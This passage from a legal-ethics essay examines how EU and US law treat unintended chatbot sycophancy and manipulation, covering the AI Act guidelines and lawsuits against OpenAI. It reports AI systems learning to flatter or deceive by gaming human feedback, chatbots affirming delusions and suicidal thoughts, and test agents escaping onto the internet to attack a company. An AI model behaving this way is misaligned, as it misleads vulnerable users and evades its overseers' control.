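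The same agency can also act against "unfair" practices. It must show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. This test is close to the proportionality condition of double effect, but intention is not part of it. A developer could defend its chatbot by citing the benefits, but not by arguing that the flattery was a side effect.

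### The EU ban on manipulation and deception

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act explicitly covers unintended manipulation. It bans AI systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the European Commission's original proposal covered only systems meant to change behaviour. Negotiators later added the words "or the effect".

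The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) discusses preference training directly. Paragraph 69 interprets the ban as covering systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contains many examples of them or because reinforcement learning from human feedback "can be 'gamed'". Among its sources for this, the Commission cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which warned about reward hacking in 2016.

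Paragraph 73 extends the point to deception. A system may learn to deceive simply because doing so improves its performance at the task its developers gave it. The Commission concludes in paragraph 83 that an intention to distort people's behaviour is sufficient for the ban to apply, but not necessary.

This is hard to reconcile with the word "purposefully". The Commission answers that a technique can be manipulative because of what it objectively aims to do, and that the aim can be the system's rather than the company's. This resembles Park and colleagues' definition of deception, which also doesn't depend on what anyone had in mind. A developer could reply that this reading gives "purposefully" almost no effect. That objection is weaker for deceptive techniques, because the Commission lists them separately and defines them as presenting false or misleading information with the objective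 or the effect of deceiving people.

Even on the Commission's reading, the ban has several limits:

- The technique must substantially reduce people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The resulting harm must be significant. The Commission considers its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it is reversible.
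- There must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour and from there to the harm.
- Manipulation that is "merely incidental" does not count, provided that the company took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

A chatbot that praises a dull poem would fall well short of the ban. The Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that its provider built to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise without rest or water, and a heart attack is reasonably likely as a result, the ban applies even if the provider intended none of this. A chatbot that congratulates someone for stopping their medication looks similar, but an authority would still have to show that the praise affected what the person did.

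The exemption for incidental behaviour is the obvious defence for a developer that did not aim at flattery, but the Commission does not define "incidental". It contrasts incidental manipulation with manipulation that a system learns by gaming its feedback. Flattery that a model learned because raters rewarded it therefore seems to fall outside the exemption. A random factual mistake fits the exemption better. The Commission accepts that a model that incidentally makes things up may not be using deceptive techniques, particularly if the provider has told users about the model's limitations, added safeguards, and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and education. General-purpose chatbots routinely answer health questions, so their developers may struggle to meet the last condition.

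Foresight and precautions replace intention in this scheme. The Commission gives particular weight to whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable measures against it. It recommends that companies clearly explain a system's limits, give users controls and adopt industry-standard safeguards. A company is not responsible for outside factors that it could neither foresee nor control, such as a user's depression after events in their personal life.

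Knowledge also matters under the neighbouring ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The Commission would not automatically treat a system that disadvantages poor people because of biased data as exploiting them, but it would if the provider knows that the system unlawfully discriminates and that significant harm is likely, and does not correct it.

The Commission explains the bans partly by the danger of reducing people "to mere tools for achieving certain ends", which is very close to Quinn's objection to using people. But Quinn's principle singles out agents who deliberately involve others in their plans, while the ban also covers companies that had no such plan. That reason is therefore narrower than the rule. The Commission also mentions protecting people's ability to make their own decisions, which explains the wider coverage better.

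Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the bans authoritatively. The ban has applied since February 2025 and the fines since August 2025, but no authority appears to have fined a developer for sycophancy under it. The reading in paragraph 69 is therefore still only the Commission's opinion.

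### The American lawsuits

In the United States, people who say a chatbot harmed them have mostly relied on older laws. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from people who loved him. Their original complaint blamed his death on deliberate design choices, including sycophancy.

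The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of strict product liability and negligence, for both the product's design and the lack of warnings. Strict liability does not require them to prove that OpenAI was at fault. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was defective because it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. But Time magazine reported in October 2025 that, according to their lawyers, the amended complaint changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

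According to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, OpenAI argues in its defence that Adam misused ChatGPT and that the company's liability is limited. Misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. This case may therefore depend more on how OpenAI could have expected vulnerable teenagers to use ChatGPT than on how it wanted them to use it.

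In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines'. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions and endorsed their suicidal thoughts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization, filed four more suits in San Francisco in October and expects them to join the same proceeding.

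In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and its lawsuit makes the most direct claim that sycophancy was intentional. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI makes money when ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it, and that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users talking "by any means, regardless of truth" because this increases usage, training data and the company's market value. In a passage on teenagers, the complaint calls the friend-like design reckless at best and wilful at worst.

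If Florida proved this, OpenAI would be a retention developer, or something worse. But much of the evidence in the complaint concerns what ChatGPT did, not what anyone at OpenAI planned. For example, Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a great mathematical discovery while talking to ChatGPT. A former OpenAI safety researcher examined his conversations and found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT told Brooks he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one immediately. This shows how flattery can bring in money, but not that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to flatter users for that purpose.

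Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT answered "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was correct. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the complaint also uses OpenAI's admission in April 2025 that GPT-4o's answers had become too supportive. OpenAI wrote about unintended side effects in the same statement, so the admission is better evidence that OpenAI knew about the flattery afterwards than that OpenAI had wanted it. The internal records that 42 attorneys general demanded in June could be more revealing.

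Florida can win without proving an intention to deceive, because its consumer law does not require one. To meet the law's test for unfairness, it argues that the harms are substantial, outweigh the benefits, and are ones consumers cannot reasonably avoid. Wilfulness affects the civil penalties, but the statute's definition is much less demanding than the ordinary meaning of the word, since it covers a company that knew or *should have known* that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

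On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. Their main charge, Bernard and Hendrix explain, is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states use whistleblowers' statements to argue that OpenAI should have known of the dangers, and they present some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that prosecutors described this as a "reckless pursuit of profit". The states therefore accuse OpenAI of both recklessness and something close to intention in the same suits.

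In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI answered that it has built protections for younger users that many competitors lack, and that "no system can be perfect". It also asked for industry-wide policies. Saying that no system is perfect is a reasonable answer to a claim that some harm occurred, but a poor answer to the main charge, because a company that knows its product is imperfect can describe it accurately.

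California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The case concerns AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), not sycophancy. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

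Bonta alleges that OpenAI took a known risk and gave false assurances about it, but he does not claim that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone. A critic would make roughly the same accusation against a developer that foresaw flattery. Both California and the eight states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people in its own statements, so they can avoid the question of whether a chatbot can lie.

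Courts have decided little about this so far. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a family's claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, and rejected its argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal claim. In April 2026 another federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI had argued that a parallel case in state court should take priority, so the ruling concerned procedure, not liability. Neither ruling establishes that OpenAI intended its models to flatter people, or that flattery caused anyone's death.

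### What strict rules are for

Lawmakers have practical reasons to ignore intention, so the fact that they often do so doesn't show that it matters little morally. Suppose that a flattering model will cost users $10 million and that the developer could prevent this for $3 million. If users have to prove intention and succeed only 20% of the time, the developer can expect to pay $2 million and will save money by doing nothing. If they only have to prove that the model was misleading and succeed 80% of the time, the developer can expect to pay $8 million and will fix the model, even though its state of mind is the same.

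Compensation is another reason for strict liability. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor argued that manufacturers should be liable for defective products even without negligence, partly because they can insure against injuries and spread the cost among their customers, whereas one injury can overwhelm the person who suffers it. This argument does not imply that a careful manufacturer has done anything shameful. Strict rules can also make developers too cautious, since a developer that has to pay whenever its chatbot gives bad encouragement may train it to discourage everyone.

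Punishment is better evidence of what lawmakers think about blame, because it expresses condemnation as well as transferring money. Intention often matters when punishment is decided. When authorities set a fine under the AI Act, they must consider whether the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and anything it did to reduce the harm. An unintended violation is still a violation, but the fine may be smaller.

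The law sometimes punishes indifference as severely as intention, however. California allows punitive damages for "malice", which includes both conduct meant to injure people and despicable conduct in conscious disregard of their safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), an appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a collision. Although Ford did not want anyone to be burned, the court found enough evidence that its managers had known from crash tests that the tank was dangerous and had decided against inexpensive fixes to save money.

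The Model Penal Code also has an exception to its ranking. Killing someone recklessly is normally manslaughter, a less serious crime than murder. But it is murder, like killing on purpose, if the recklessness shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life".
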